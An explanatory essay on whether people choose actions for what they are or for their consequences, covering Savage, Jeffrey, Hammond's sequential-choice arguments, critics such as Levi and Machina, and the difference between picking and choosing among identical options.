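# Choosing an action for what it is or for what it leads to

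## Two ways to select an action

A person can choose among actions in two ways. She can predict what each would bring about and take the one with the best predicted results, or she can choose by what the actions themselves are, whatever they would bring about. Decision theorists, who study how people choose and ought to choose, have built their main tools for the first way. Philosophers of action, who study what it is to do something intentionally and for a reason, disagree about whether the second is a real alternative. Those who doubt it suspect that every such choice is really a choice by results, a matter of taste, or a toss-up.

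*Decision Theory* (Bradley, 2014) gives the example of a traveller who can walk to an appointment and arrive a little late, or take a bus. If traffic is light, the bus will get her there early; if it is heavy, she will be very late and may lose the appointment. She can choose by results, weighing arrival times, the ticket price and the likely traffic. Or she can choose walking for what it is, because she is someone who goes places on foot. She would then walk even if she were sure that the bus would get her there at the same time, at the same cost and in the same mood. If she walks for the exercise, or because it puts her in a good mood, she is still choosing by results.

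### Terms and a decision table

An *option* is an action that a chooser can either take or not take at the moment of choice. Its *narrow outcome* is what follows from the action, excluding the fact that she took it. If she walks, for example, the narrow outcome is that she arrives a little late and has bought no ticket. An option's *broad outcome* is everything that is the case if she takes it, including the action itself, so in this example it also includes the fact that she walked. *Outcome-based selection* means selecting an option only by its predicted narrow outcomes. *Act-based selection* means selecting an option by features of the action itself, regardless of what follows.

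The words *ranking* and *aim* are also easy to confuse. A *ranking* is an ordering of outcomes from better to worse, with ties allowed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* entry, the standard theory requires a ranking to cover every pair of alternatives and to be transitive, so that if B is at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. An *aim* is a state of affairs that the chooser is trying to bring about, so having one involves more than ranking outcomes. A person with no travel plans can rank Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff as holiday destinations, while a person who aims to be in Cardiff by Friday will look up trains and, if the first is full, look for another.

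A decision table lists the options as rows and the *states* as columns. A state is a way the world might be that affects how the options turn out but is outside the chooser's control. Each cell holds an outcome, here with the value Bradley's traveller gives it.

| | Heavy traffic | Light traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Very late, ticket bought (−2) | Early, ticket bought (1) |
| Walk | A little late, no ticket (−1) | A little late, no ticket (−1) |

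Suppose she thinks heavy and light traffic are equally likely. The *expected utility* of an option is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For the bus it is (−2 × 0.5) + (1 × 0.5) = −0.5. For walking it is −1, since she will be a little late either way. She should therefore take the bus. Walking becomes the better option only if the probability of heavy traffic is above two-thirds.

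When results are uncertain, the chooser needs to know how far apart the outcomes are, as well as how they rank. If the −2 were −10, the outcomes would stay in the same order, but the bus would score −4.5 and the traveller should walk. Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, found a way to measure these distances with gambles. The traveller compares being a little late for certain with a gamble between arriving early and arriving very late. The method is to find the chance of arriving early at which she would be equally happy with either. With the numbers in the table, that chance is one-third, so being a little late is one-third of the way up from her worst outcome to her best.

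She can answer every question about gambles without trying to bring anything about, so her answers may not reveal what she is after, though they can appear to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a related point about expected utility theory, which seems to demand both that a person's preferences be consistent and that she prefer the means to her ends. The theorems behind the theory seem to merge these demands, but there are many ways to be consistent, and surely not all of them amount to preferring the means to one's own true ends.

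### Where the act itself goes

In the calculation above, values attach to the cells. Walking has no value of its own; it is only the row in which two outcomes stand. In Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), from which the modern decision table descends, this holds by definition. Savage starts with states and outcomes (he called them consequences). An act is a function from the one to the other, that is, a rule that assigns an outcome to every state. The expected utility of an act *f* is

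U(*f*) = Σ u(*f*(sᵢ)) · P(sᵢ),

where P(sᵢ) is the probability of a state and u(*f*(sᵢ)) the value of the outcome that *f* assigns to it. The act makes a difference to the total only through those outcomes.

A function is defined entirely by its assignments, so two acts that assign the same outcome to every state are the same act. Suppose the traveller also owns a slow bicycle, which would get her there exactly as late as walking and would also be free. Its row in the table would be identical to the row for walking. Savage's theory therefore counts cycling and walking as one act, rather than as two acts of equal value, even though the traveller sees them as different.

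If the difference matters to her, she has to write "a little late, having walked" and "a little late, having cycled" in the cells. Savage's framework requires this, because an outcome has to include everything that bears on how good it is. But it creates a technical problem, because Savage's theorem needs the chooser to have preferences over every possible function from states to outcomes, including functions that nobody could carry out. Once "having walked" and "having taken the bus" are parts of outcomes, one of those functions has her walking if the traffic is heavy and taking the bus if it is light, although she must set out before she knows which. She has to rank that function too, and the more of the act she writes into the outcomes, the more impossible functions like this she has to rank.

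Richard Jeffrey, in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), removed the division between acts and outcomes. For Jeffrey the objects of desire are propositions, things that can be true or false, and an act is simply a proposition that the agent has the power to make true. "It rains this weekend" has a desirability, and so has "I walk to the appointment". To find the desirability of a proposition *p*, divide it into the different ways *pᵢ* in which it could be true, and average their desirabilities, weighting each by its probability given *p*:

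Des(*p*) = Σ Des(*pᵢ*) · P(*pᵢ* | *p*).

"I walk" can be true whether traffic is heavy or light. The traveller now assesses "I walk and the traffic is heavy" as a whole, including the walking. If she likes walking for its own sake, she may value both combinations at −0.3 instead of the table's −1. Walking then ranks above the bus, which has a value of −0.5, without anyone having to invent an impossible act.

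So Jeffrey's theory can take the act itself into account, but the figure of −0.3 does not show where it came from. A traveller who loves walking and one who merely minds lateness less could arrive at the same number. The agent's standpoint is also odd because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes, it is as if she assessed her own options from the outside, as one more set of facts that might obtain. In *Against The Tyranny of Outcomes*, the philosopher Paul Hurley makes a similar complaint against a family of theories of desire. On the account he attacks, wanting to walk becomes wanting it to be the case that one walks, and a reason to walk becomes a reason to bring it about that one walks. Hurley thinks this translation loses what it was meant to capture.

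### Three things called consequentialism

The word "consequentialism" covers three different claims about results, and a person can accept any one of them without the others.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* entry defines the ethical theory, for acts, as the view that moral rightness depends only on consequences, not on the circumstances, the intrinsic nature of the act or anything that happened before it. A classic utilitarian, who holds that the right act yields the greatest balance of pleasure over pain, can agree that breaking a promise is wrong, but only because of the harm that breaking it will cause. Having made the promise counts for nothing by itself. The theory need not describe how anyone deliberates. In a case Hurley borrows from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a vicious gangster pays for his coffee out of self-interest and a virtuous customer pays for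 hers. A consequentialist can say that both did the right thing, though they acted for very different reasons.

Decision theorists use the word "consequentialism" for an assumption about choice. As Bradley states it, when a chooser faces no uncertainty, only the outcome of the choice is relevant, not the means or process that leads to it. The economist Peter Hammond built his theorems about choices made in stages on this assumption. Bradley lists a second assumption, that there is some standard of value by which one outcome can be best. Both are needed to conclude that the chooser should take the action with the best outcome. In Bradley's account, considerations other than outcomes may still decide which actions are available to choose from, for instance by ruling out those that would violate someone's rights, but they may not affect the choice among the actions that remain.

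The remaining use describes how an agent reasons. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition*, a page from an online encyclopedia that covered mathematics and AI safety, applies the term to anything that chooses its means using predictions of their ends "plus a preference over ends". People go to the airport to get somewhere else, not because they like airports. The page distinguishes this reasoning from behaviour that only resembles it. A rat that has learned a maze may repeat a series of turns because they led to food last time, without predicting where they lead now.

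A strict Kantian rejects consequentialism as a moral theory but still reasons from consequences whenever she catches a train, and someone who accepts the theory may keep promises from habit, without predicting anything. The argument that follows concerns the assumption about choice and the description of reasoning. It applies to ethics only if someone adds a premise linking them to it, and Hurley believes that many philosophers have done so. The *Review of Paul Hurley Against the Tyranny of Outcomes* (2026), in the journal *Utilitas*, highlights his diagnosis that the standard theory of action already treats desires as reasons to bring about outcomes, and that an outcome-centred ethics then follows almost automatically.

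### The argument under test

The argument begins from the thought that a person who intentionally takes one option over another must see something in its favor. Raz, in *On The Guise of the Good*, begins his provisional statement of an ancient thesis with a similar claim, that people perform intentional actions for reasons, as they themselves see those reasons. He opens with a complaint from the philosopher David Velleman, who finds the agent of such theories a dull figure who does nothing intentionally "unless he regards it or its consequences as desirable". Velleman means this as mockery, but "it or its consequences" names the two things a person might base a selection on.

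Suppose first that the choice rests on the consequences. The traveller can know to the minute when each option would get her there, but she cannot choose on that basis until she holds some arrivals to be better than others. So she needs a ranking, and a ranking that guides action looks very much like an aim. *The Stamp Collector* (Soares, 2015) describes a robot that builds a model of the world, predicts what would follow from each of its possible actions, and takes the one with the highest predicted number of stamps. The robot is clearly trying to get stamps. Hurley rejects the general view that the end of every action is an outcome to be promoted, and finds it in the theory of rational choice as well as in ethics. The traveller's case is less clear than the robot's. She prefers being early to being a little late, but it does not obviously follow that she is trying to be early.

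Suppose instead that she chooses based on the option alone. Either it appeals to her in itself, as one flavour of ice cream appeals more than another, and all we can say is that she likes it, or nothing about it appeals to her and her choice is arbitrary. On this view, anyone who claims to have a reason for choosing an action for what it is must be reporting a taste or overlooking a result they care about.

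It matters for cases like voting whether this argument is right. Hurley quotes Elizabeth Anderson's description of a believer in expected utility on election day, for whom one ballot is so unlikely to change the result that the slightest inconvenience justifies staying at home. Many people vote anyway, and would say that voting is part of a citizen's role. If the argument is right, and they aren't aiming at some other result, then either they have a taste for voting or they have no reason to vote.

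Both halves of the argument can be challenged, and seven cases bear on different steps. A choice made in stages tests whether a person who judges only by results needs just a ranking or an aim as well. A choice between two identical tins on a shop shelf tests the opening premise, that a selection must rest on something. A shopper who takes one tin with no preference between them is *picking*, and it is a fair question whether her choice is empty in any sense that should trouble her.

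People dance for the sake of dancing and can often say a great deal about why, which bears on the comparison with ice cream. A person may refuse to make a false promise because of the principle she would be acting on, which raises the question of whether taste and emptiness are the only possibilities left once results are set aside. A guest may want a mango but not want to be the one who takes the last one in the bowl. This case puts the division between an act and its consequences in doubt, because if her having taken the last mango counts as part of the outcome, the argument's two branches begin to overlap.

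Whether anyone chooses an action for what it is, rather than for what it leads to, is partly a question of fact. Laboratory experiments on lying and giving address it by varying the act while holding the result fixed. A related question is whether a machine that ranks actions by its overseer's ratings, and always takes the highest-rated one, must also be trying to bring something about.

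## A choice made in stages: what judging only by results commits you to

A traveller who judges only by results might prefer Amsterdam to Bangkok because the flight is shorter, Bangkok to Cardiff because the weather is better, and Cardiff to Amsterdam because it is cheaper. Each preference concerns results and settles the choice when only those two cities are available. Together the preferences are circular, so they do not rank the cities. If she can accept that, choosing by results requires less than the argument being tested assumes, because it does not require a ranking.

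Peter Hammond argued that she can't, because someone can always offer her the same three cities in stages. He published the core of the argument in 1977. According to the abstract in *Rational Individual Choice and Consequentialism*, a University of Warwick list of his papers, a person can turn a once-and-for-all choice into consistent choices at every stage, however the problem is structured, if and only if her choices correspond to an ordering. *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) extended the argument to risky choices.

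Hammond (2022), in *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences*, rebuilt the theory around regret that a person could have foreseen. Bad luck in a well-judged gamble does not count. In an example he takes from Savage, a man buying a car for $2,134.56 is tempted to add a radio, which would bring the price to $2,228.41, because the difference seems trivial. Then he reflects that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio for it.

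### Two requirements on decision trees

A *decision tree* is a diagram of a choice made in stages. At a *decision node* the chooser takes one of several branches. At a *chance node* something outside her control determines which branch comes next. Every path through the tree ends in an outcome. The part of the tree beyond a given node is a *subtree*, which is a smaller decision tree. Hammond lets outcomes include anything that matters to the chooser, but a narrower notion of outcome is enough to follow the argument.

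Hammond, in *Consequentialism, Non-Archimedean Probabilities, and Lexicographic Expected Utility*, describes the conditions in words. The chooser must have at least one acceptable move at every decision node of every finite tree, including trees that nobody will ever put in front of her. Her behaviour must then meet two main requirements, which need names because critics attack them separately:

- *Tree equivalence*: if two trees offer the same set of outcomes, the outcomes she may end up with are the same in both.
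- *Subtree consistency*: she behaves at a node in the middle of a tree exactly as she would if the tree began there.

Both have some appeal for a person who judges only by results. The order in which a travel agent brings out the tickets is not a result of the trip, so it seems it should not affect where she goes. Branches she has already passed are not results of what she does next, so it seems they should not affect her next move. Hammond's conditions apply to the moves she actually makes and do not require her to keep to her plans. He points out that a plan made at the start fixes only the first move, because she can revise the rest when she gets there.

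### Why a circle leaves nothing to choose

Suppose the travel agent offers the traveller all three tickets and she has to take one. (If she can also stay at home, that is a fourth option and belongs in the tree. Hammond quotes the economist Kenneth Arrow: "Abstention from a decision cannot exist.") Suppose she takes Amsterdam.

Now the agent offers the same cities in two stages. She can take Bangkok today, or she can turn it down and choose between Amsterdam and Cardiff tomorrow. The possible outcomes are the same three, so by tree equivalence she must again end up in Amsterdam. To do that, she must turn down Bangkok today and take Amsterdam tomorrow. But she takes Cardiff when only Amsterdam and Cardiff are on offer, so by subtree consistency she takes Cardiff tomorrow as well. She therefore can't take Amsterdam when offered all three at once.

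The agent can do the same to the other two cities, each time saving for tomorrow the one that beats her choice.

| Her choice from all three | On offer today | Left for tomorrow | What she takes tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam | Bangkok | Amsterdam or Cardiff | Cardiff |
| Bangkok | Cardiff | Amsterdam or Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Cardiff | Amsterdam | Bangkok or Cardiff | Bangkok |

No city survives, and she has to take one. Anyone who meets both requirements therefore has no circles in her preferences.

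Ties in a ranking must also be consistent. Hammond calls one option "at least as good as" another if the chooser finds it acceptable when those two are the only options. She must accept something from every pair, so the relation compares every pair. To show that it is transitive, he uses two facts, both derived by leaving the choice between a pair to the later stage. First, an option that is acceptable from a larger set is also acceptable when paired with any other member of that set. Second, if an option is acceptable from the set, so is any member that is at least as good as it.

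Now suppose Amsterdam is at least as good as Bangkok, and Bangkok is at least as good as Cardiff. When all three are available, at least one is acceptable. If Cardiff is acceptable, so is Bangkok, and if Bangkok is acceptable, so is Amsterdam. Amsterdam must therefore be acceptable among the three, which makes it acceptable when Cardiff is the only alternative. So Amsterdam is at least as good as Cardiff, which shows that the relation "at least as good as" is transitive.

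The result rules out preferences that leave outcomes incomparable, as well as preferences that run in circles. Hammond notes this implication and accepts it. Suppose a traveller would accept either Amsterdam or Bangkok because she can't compare them, rather than because she finds them equally good. A free hotel breakfast makes Amsterdam better, but it is too small to settle the comparison with Bangkok. She would then accept plain Amsterdam when the alternative is Bangkok, and Bangkok when the alternative is Amsterdam with breakfast. This breaks transitivity, because she would never take plain Amsterdam when she could have the breakfast.

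A better-known argument against circular preferences is the *money pump*. In Gustafsson's (2022) version, a person starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get back to A. The traveller would end up with her original Amsterdam ticket and less money. This argument assumes that she cares about money and accepts each trade as it comes. Hammond assumes neither and relies instead on tree equivalence. Much of the dispute is about whether a person who judges by results has to accept tree equivalence.

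### Adding chance

Suppose the traveller goes to Cardiff if a coin lands tails, and chooses between Amsterdam and Bangkok if it lands heads. Subtree consistency implies that the toss makes no difference to that choice, so if she prefers Amsterdam, she takes Amsterdam. Now suppose the agent asks her to choose between two lottery tickets before the toss. Both give Cardiff on tails, but one gives Amsterdam on heads and the other gives Bangkok. Tree equivalence implies that she must choose the ticket that gives Amsterdam.

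This is the *independence axiom*. Let λ, μ and ν be any three lotteries over outcomes, let α be a probability between 0 and 1, and read ≿ as "at least as good as". Then

λ ≿ μ if and only if αλ + (1 − α)ν ≿ αμ + (1 − α)ν.

The left-hand mixture gives λ with probability α, and the right-hand one gives μ with probability α. Both give ν otherwise, so ν should make no difference to the comparison. Hammond has to exclude branches with zero probability because if α were 0, both mixtures would be ν and would tie, and the axiom would then make every λ tie with every μ.

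Many people break the independence axiom, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. In his first problem, they choose a million for certain over a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. In his second, they choose a 10% chance of five million over an 11% chance of one million. Both problems can be presented in stages. The chooser has an 11% chance of reaching a node where she can take either a million for certain or a 10-in-11 chance of five million. Otherwise she gets a million in the first problem and nothing in the second. The node is the same in both problems, so by subtree consistency she must choose the same way there. Savage's own first answers followed Allais's pattern, and he decided that he had made an error like the car buyer's.

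A ranking can satisfy independence and still not fit any set of utilities. Hammond's example, adapted to the three cities, is a traveller who first minimises her chance of Cardiff, then, among lotteries that tie on that, maximises her chance of Amsterdam. No improvement in her chance of Amsterdam will make her accept even a tiny extra chance of Cardiff. Hammond rules this out by adding *continuity*, which in effect prevents a strict preference from depending on a vanishingly small change in probability. With continuity, the traveller chooses as if she were maximising expected utility.

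All of this assumes that she knows the probabilities. When a tree also contains events of unknown probability, the two requirements imply a version of Savage's *sure-thing principle*. If she prefers one option to another given that it rains, and the two have the same result if it stays dry, then she prefers the first before she knows the weather. Hammond adds two assumptions to derive numerical probabilities. Every state of the world must contain three outcomes that she ranks strictly one above another, and her ranking of outcomes must not change from state to state. She then acts as if she assigned every state a probability above zero and maximised expected utility.

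How much this proves is open to question, and Hammond himself has made modest claims for it. In *Consequentialism and Bayesian Rationality in Normal Form Games*, he writes that his arguments "do not really justify" this standard of rationality. He thinks they show that people who defend other theories should explain how they would choose in stages, instead of discussing only one-off choices.

### Whether a ranking is an aim

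A traveller who does not care where she goes meets both requirements. In every tree she may end up with anything the tree offers, so trees with the same outcomes give the same results, and she treats each subtree as she would if it stood alone. She ranks all cities, and all lotteries over cities, equally, and is not trying to bring anything about. Hammond's theorem allows for her because it does not assume that some outcomes are strictly better than others. He calls that assumption *non-triviality* and adds it only for the later results about utilities and probabilities.

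But judging only by results can't determine which ticket she picks, because that takes at least one strict preference. The harder case is a traveller who strictly prefers Amsterdam to Bangkok and Bangkok to Cardiff. She will follow a path to Amsterdam in any decision tree that has one, however many steps it takes, and she will look like someone trying to get there.

But she might be copying her sister, who has the same ranking. Hammond remarks that his conditions do not presume that the chooser is seeking good outcomes. Behaviour can meet them whatever produces it. So a strict ranking that merely describes her choices does not give her an aim. But if she uses the ranking, and buys a train ticket to the airport today because the flight to Amsterdam leaves tomorrow, it is hard to deny that she has one. The case for an aim seems strongest when a person takes steps for the sake of a later result,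 and weakest when she makes a single choice between two results offered to her.

The requirements also don't determine which ranking she should have. She can settle the three comparisons between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff in 27 ways, if ties are allowed. Hammond's first result eliminates 14 of these, including the circle. The remaining 13 include every possible order of the cities and the complete tie.

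The sociologist Max Weber argued in his 1904 essay on objectivity in the social sciences that a scientist can tell a person whether her means suit her end, what else those means will bring about, and which other values she will have to sacrifice to reach the end. But the scientist can't use that knowledge to tell her which values to adopt. She has to weigh them by her own conscience and view of the world. Choosing values by the consequences of holding them doesn't help, because she would then need to rank those consequences, which raises the same question again.

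Hammond recognises this gap in *Rationality in Economics*. He recalls that earlier thinkers proposed actual goals, such as Jeremy Bentham's surplus of pleasure over pain, while later economists assumed only that consumers maximise some subjective utility that nobody can observe. He thinks rationality has come to mean little more than structural consistency and needs supplementing.

### Levi and the case against tree equivalence

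The philosopher Isaac Levi rejected the demand for a ranking, and Hammond (1992), in *Consequentialist Decision Theory and Utilitarian Ethics*, lists him among the few notable critics of standard decision theory to do so. Levi thought that a person does not always have to resolve a conflict between values before she acts. If she has not resolved it, she may take any option that is best on some permissible way of weighing those values against each other.

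Suppose the traveller cares about weather and price and has not settled how much each matters. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| | Weather | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Bangkok | 10 | 0 |
| Amsterdam | 4 | 4 |
| Cardiff | 0 | 10 |

Amsterdam scores 4 however she divides the weight between the two standards. For every division, Bangkok or Cardiff scores at least 5, so Amsterdam is never the best of the three. But Amsterdam beats Bangkok whenever weather has less than 40% of the weight, so it is acceptable when those two are the only options. If the agent offers her Cardiff today or a choice between Amsterdam and Bangkok tomorrow, she may end up in Amsterdam, which she would never have chosen if offered all three at once. Her choices violate tree equivalence, even though she considered only results at both stages.

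Hammond has a good reply. Any weighting that favours Amsterdam over Bangkok tomorrow gives price more than 60% of the weight, and on that weighting Cardiff scores above 6. So by the standard that justifies her trip to Amsterdam, she should have taken the Cardiff ticket she turned down. He objects more generally that the main rivals to his theory lead people to revise their plans when nothing unforeseen has happened.

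Levi's answer depends on what counts as an option. Levi (2012), in *Consequentialism and sequential choice*, opens with the difference between a tree that someone works through in stages (the *extensive form*) and the same problem treated as a single choice among complete plans (the *normal form*). He holds that at the first stage she can only predict tomorrow's choice, not make it. If she predicts that she may end up in Amsterdam, she can take Cardiff today and avoid the regret. The staging still affects where she may end up, since she would have accepted Bangkok from the full set, but she no longer gets a result that she could have foreseen to be worse. Levi seems right that judging every available action by its results is a weaker commitment than tree equivalence, which Hammond's first result depends on.

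One can reject Hammond's argument without abandoning arguments of this kind. In *What are the minimal requirements of rational choice?*, Katie Steele criticises it and then constructs a related one in the style of a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them all. In her version the bets come one after another. Her argument relies on a result that the chooser has reason to dislike, rather than on tree equivalence.

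### Machina's mother and the case against subtree consistency

The economist Mark Machina published his example in 1989. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent between giving it to Abigail and giving it to Benjamin, and would rather give it to either than to neither. But she would most like to toss a coin for it. The idea comes from Peter Diamond, who in 1967 compared a policy that gives everything to one person for certain with a policy that gives each of two people an even chance. He preferred the even chance because it is fairer to the person who would otherwise get nothing.

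The mother violates independence by preferring to toss a coin. If she thinks it equally good for either child to have the treat, a fair toss should be no better than giving it to either one. When the coin lands in Abigail's favour, Benjamin points out that his mother can again either give Abigail the treat or toss a coin for it, and that she has always said she prefers to toss. By subtree consistency he is right, and she ought to keep tossing for as long as the tree allows. She refuses, and tells him that he has had his chance.

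Most people would side with her. Her choice also leaves her no worse off by her own standards, since one toss already gives each child an even chance and a second would not be any fairer. Machina concludes that a risk someone has already run can matter to what she should do next, and gives up subtree consistency.

Hammond would describe the outcome more fully, so that "Abigail gets it after a fair toss" differs from "Abigail gets it without one". He thinks many familiar criticisms of the theory disappear once everything relevant is counted as part of the consequence, though he doesn't include Machina among the critics who misunderstand it. If outcomes are described narrowly, the mother's refusal does depart from judging by results, because her reason is something that has already happened.

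Other people have reasons that concern things that never happened. Perea (2025), in *Consequentialism in dynamic games*, describes an argument with a friend called Barbara. You have decided to leave the room and only have to choose whether to slam the door. You might slam it if you believe Barbara would have started shouting had you stayed, and leave quietly if you believe she would have kept calm. What she would have done lies on a branch you did not take, so your choice depends on something outside the subtree in front of you.

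Edward McClennen defended a more deliberate way of looking back in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), where he separates several conditions that Hammond had treated as one. His *resolute* chooser rejects subtree consistency. She adopts a plan and carries it out, even at a node where she would choose differently if the tree began there. A resolute traveller with circular preferences can therefore choose Amsterdam from the three cities. When the agent offers them in stages, she turns down Bangkok today and takes Amsterdam tomorrow, even though she would choose Cardiff over Amsterdam if offered only those two. The derivation then fails, but her reason for taking Amsterdam is her earlier decision, which is not a fact about where either ticket leads.

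Johanna Thoma objects on different grounds to using staged choices to defend independence. In *Instrumental rationality without separability*, Thoma (2018) says the strongest such defence is that people who violate independence do badly by their own lights in some staged choices. She asks whether a person's attitude to an uncertain prospect helps to define her ends, or whether she values the prospect only for the outcomes it may lead to. For example, if an even chance for each child is part of what Machina's mother wants, it is hard to say that she has failed by her own lights. To show that she has, a critic must first show that she cares only about who gets the treat.

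### Caring about probabilities without a utility function

Game theorists usually assign each player a utility at the end of every path through a game and assume that she maximises its expected value. Perea asks whether this captures the idea that a player cares only about the possible outcomes of her strategies. He expresses that idea as a condition on her preferences. If strategies A and B in one situation have the same outcome probabilities as strategies C and D in another, with A matching C and B matching D, she must rank A against B as she ranks C against D. Preferences that come from utilities on outcomes always satisfy this condition, but he shows that a player's preferences can satisfy it even when no such utilities exist.

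His counterexample has three players. One of them has three strategies, here called P, Q and R, and the other two can act in four combinations. Each cell of the table contains the outcome and, in brackets, a number that represents her preferences.

| | Others do 1 | Others do 2 | Others do 3 | Others do 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | z₁ (−1) | z₃ (0) | z₁ (1) | z₄ (0) |
| Q | z₅ (0) | z₂ (0) | z₆ (0) | z₂ (0) |
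| R | z₇ (0) | z₇ (0) | z₈ (0) | z₈ (0) |

Whatever she believes the others will do, she takes the strategy with the highest average. She seems indifferent between z₇ and z₂ (second column) and between z₂ and z₈ (fourth column), so z₇ and z₈ should tie. But she also seems to prefer z₇ to z₁ (first column) and z₁ to z₈ (third column). Her preferences over outcomes therefore appear intransitive.

She still meets Perea's condition, because the outcome probabilities of any two different strategies determine her beliefs. If she knows how likely P is to lead to z₃ and z₄, she knows the probabilities of columns 2 and 4. If she also knows how likely R is to lead to z₇ and z₈, she can work out columns 1 and 3 by subtraction. The outcome probabilities of Q and either P or R also determine all four columns. So if each of two different strategies has the same outcome probabilities in one situation as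 in another, she has the same beliefs in both situations and could hardly rank the strategies differently, which means the condition places no restriction on her.

Her preferences lack what Perea calls *additive preference intensities*. The strength of her preference for z₇ over z₂, plus that for z₂ over z₈, should equal the total she gets by going through z₁ instead. In the table, the total is 0 + 0 through z₂ but 1 + 1 through z₁. No single utility for each outcome can produce both totals.

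Perea proves that the gap closes if the player has only two strategies, if everyone observes all past choices, or if there are only two players and neither forgets what she has done or learned. He assumes that outcomes are the sequences of actions actually taken, that some table of numbers like the one above represents the player's preferences, and that none of her strategies is at least as good as another under every belief and better under some. His counterexample fits none of these three cases, partly because one of the players can't fully see what the others have done.

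The traveller in Hammond's theorem has no such escape, because Hammond can offer her a choice between just two outcomes, whichever two he likes, and see which she takes. Perea's player never faces a direct choice between z₇ and z₁. Within a single game, it seems, a person can care only about the probabilities of outcomes and still have no consistent ranking of those outcomes. Hammond gets his ranking by also requiring the traveller to have a choice for every possible decision tree.

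## Two identical tins: selection when nothing favours either option

A ranking can contain ties, and Hammond's requirements leave open how to break them. Suppose a shopper wants tomato soup for dinner and finds two identical tins at the front of the shelf. Either would give her the same dinner at the same price. She takes one, but has no reason for choosing it over the other.

In *Picking and Choosing* (*Social Research*, 1977), the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser describe a shopper facing identical tins of Campbell's soup on a supermarket shelf. By their definition, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*, a person *chooses* among alternatives when her taking one of them is "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them". The shopper is indifferent between the tins, so she *picks*.

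Picking requires more than indifference. Ulatowski's *Future Intentions, Plans, and the Problem of Buridan’s Ass* lists three conditions, and the shopper meets all of them: she can take only one of the two tins, she prefers neither to the other, and she prefers having one to having none. Without the last condition, she could just as well take neither.

### The donkey between two bales

Ulatowski's conditions describe an old problem. In the traditional story, a hungry donkey stands midway between two equal bales of hay, has no reason to choose one over the other, and starves. The story is named after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, although it does not appear in his surviving works. A person who acts only on her preferences seems to be in the same position as the donkey.

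The donkey starves only if it needs a reason to prefer one bale to the other before it can move. But it ranks the two bales equally and both far above starving, so standing still is the only option its ranking rules out. It can eat from either bale without a reason to prefer that one.

Something must still determine which tin the shopper takes. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser answered that people can act as a kind of chance device in these situations, and constantly do. Life in a commercial society would be much harder if people tried to choose every time. Sunstein agrees that people pick throughout ordinary life, in the grocery store, online and even in the voting booth. He adds that picking is easier than choosing, and that government officials sometimes do well to pick too.

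Gottfried Leibniz thought that exact ties never occur, because the world on the donkey's left always differs in some way from the world on its right. The same is true of the shelf. One tin may be a few millimetres closer, or the shopper may be right-handed. These facts can cause her hand to go where it does without being her reasons for taking that tin. If the distance affects her without her caring about it, she has picked the tin rather than chosen it. She would be choosing if she noticed that one tin was closer and took it to save effort.

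She could also adopt a rule, such as always taking the tin on the left. The rule would give her a reason to take that tin, but unless something favours it over the opposite rule, she would be picking between rules instead of between tins.

The shopper is a counterexample to one reading of the claim that a person who intentionally takes one option over another must see something in its favour. She takes the left tin intentionally and sees something in its favour, since it contains the soup she wants, but she sees nothing that favours it over the tin beside it. The claim is therefore true of her if it means that she needs a reason to take the tin, but false if it means that she needs a reason to take it rather than the other. Someone could defend this stronger version by restricting it to selections made for a reason, but then it would no longer cover picking.

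The shopper also selects by results. She wants dinner, and the two dinners tie. Looking harder at results would not help her, so her pick can't be the result of attending to the action instead. Selecting by the action itself can also leave a choice unsettled. A traveller who walks because she is someone who goes places on foot has a reason to walk rather than take the bus, but she may have no reason to use one pavement rather than the other. Whether a choice is empty depends on whether the options differ in a way that the chooser cares about, so the tins don't support the suspicion that act-based choice must be empty. The shopper's pick also isn't the motiveless act that the novelist André Gide imagined, since she has a good motive for buying soup.

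### When the options cannot be compared

A person may also lack a preference because she can't compare her options. For example, a traveller might be willing to go to either Amsterdam or Bangkok, and still have no preference if the Amsterdam hotel added a free breakfast. The cities differ in many ways that matter to her, but some differences favour Amsterdam and others favour Bangkok, and she has no way to weigh them against each other.

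A small improvement would break a tie. If one of two identical tins came with a ten-pence coupon, the shopper would take that tin.

The two situations can feel very different, since people agonise over careers but not over tins. Ullmann-Margalit (2007), in *Difficult Choices*, describes difficult choices as typically involving weighty consequences and a clash of values. She argues that rational choice theory has no room for them, because if the aim is to maximise some value, the only possible difficulty is in the calculation. In an earlier essay, *Opting*, she treats the standard theory as suited mainly to medium-sized decisions. Very small decisions need separate treatment, and so do very big ones that transform the person who makes them. The big ones might resist comparison because, if a decision will change what someone values, she may not know whether to judge it by her present values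 or her later ones.

### What tossing a coin can cost

In *Randomization vs. Selection*, the economist Eric Danan (2010) argued that someone who chooses by flipping a coin loses nothing when the options tie but can lose money when they are incomparable.

Suppose the traveller holds a ticket to Amsterdam and £10. She can't compare Bangkok with Amsterdam, and £10 is too little to change that, so she can't compare Bangkok with Amsterdam plus £10 either. The travel agent offers her a ticket to Bangkok in exchange for her Amsterdam ticket and the £10. She tosses a coin to decide. If she accepts, he then offers to exchange the Bangkok ticket for a plain Amsterdam ticket, and she tosses again.

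| First toss | Second toss | What she ends with | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | No second offer | Amsterdam and £10 | 1/2 |
| Accept | Refuse | Bangkok | 1/4 |
| Accept | Accept | Amsterdam | 1/4 |

A quarter of the time, she ends up with her original ticket but is £10 poorer. Her expected loss is £10 × 1/4 = £2.50. This counts no gain or loss when she ends up with Bangkok, because she can't say whether she is then better or worse off.

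The agent can also repeat his offers until she holds a plain Amsterdam ticket. The chance that she holds one is 25% after one round, 50% after two and about 69% after three. If he continues long enough, she is almost certain to lose the full £10.

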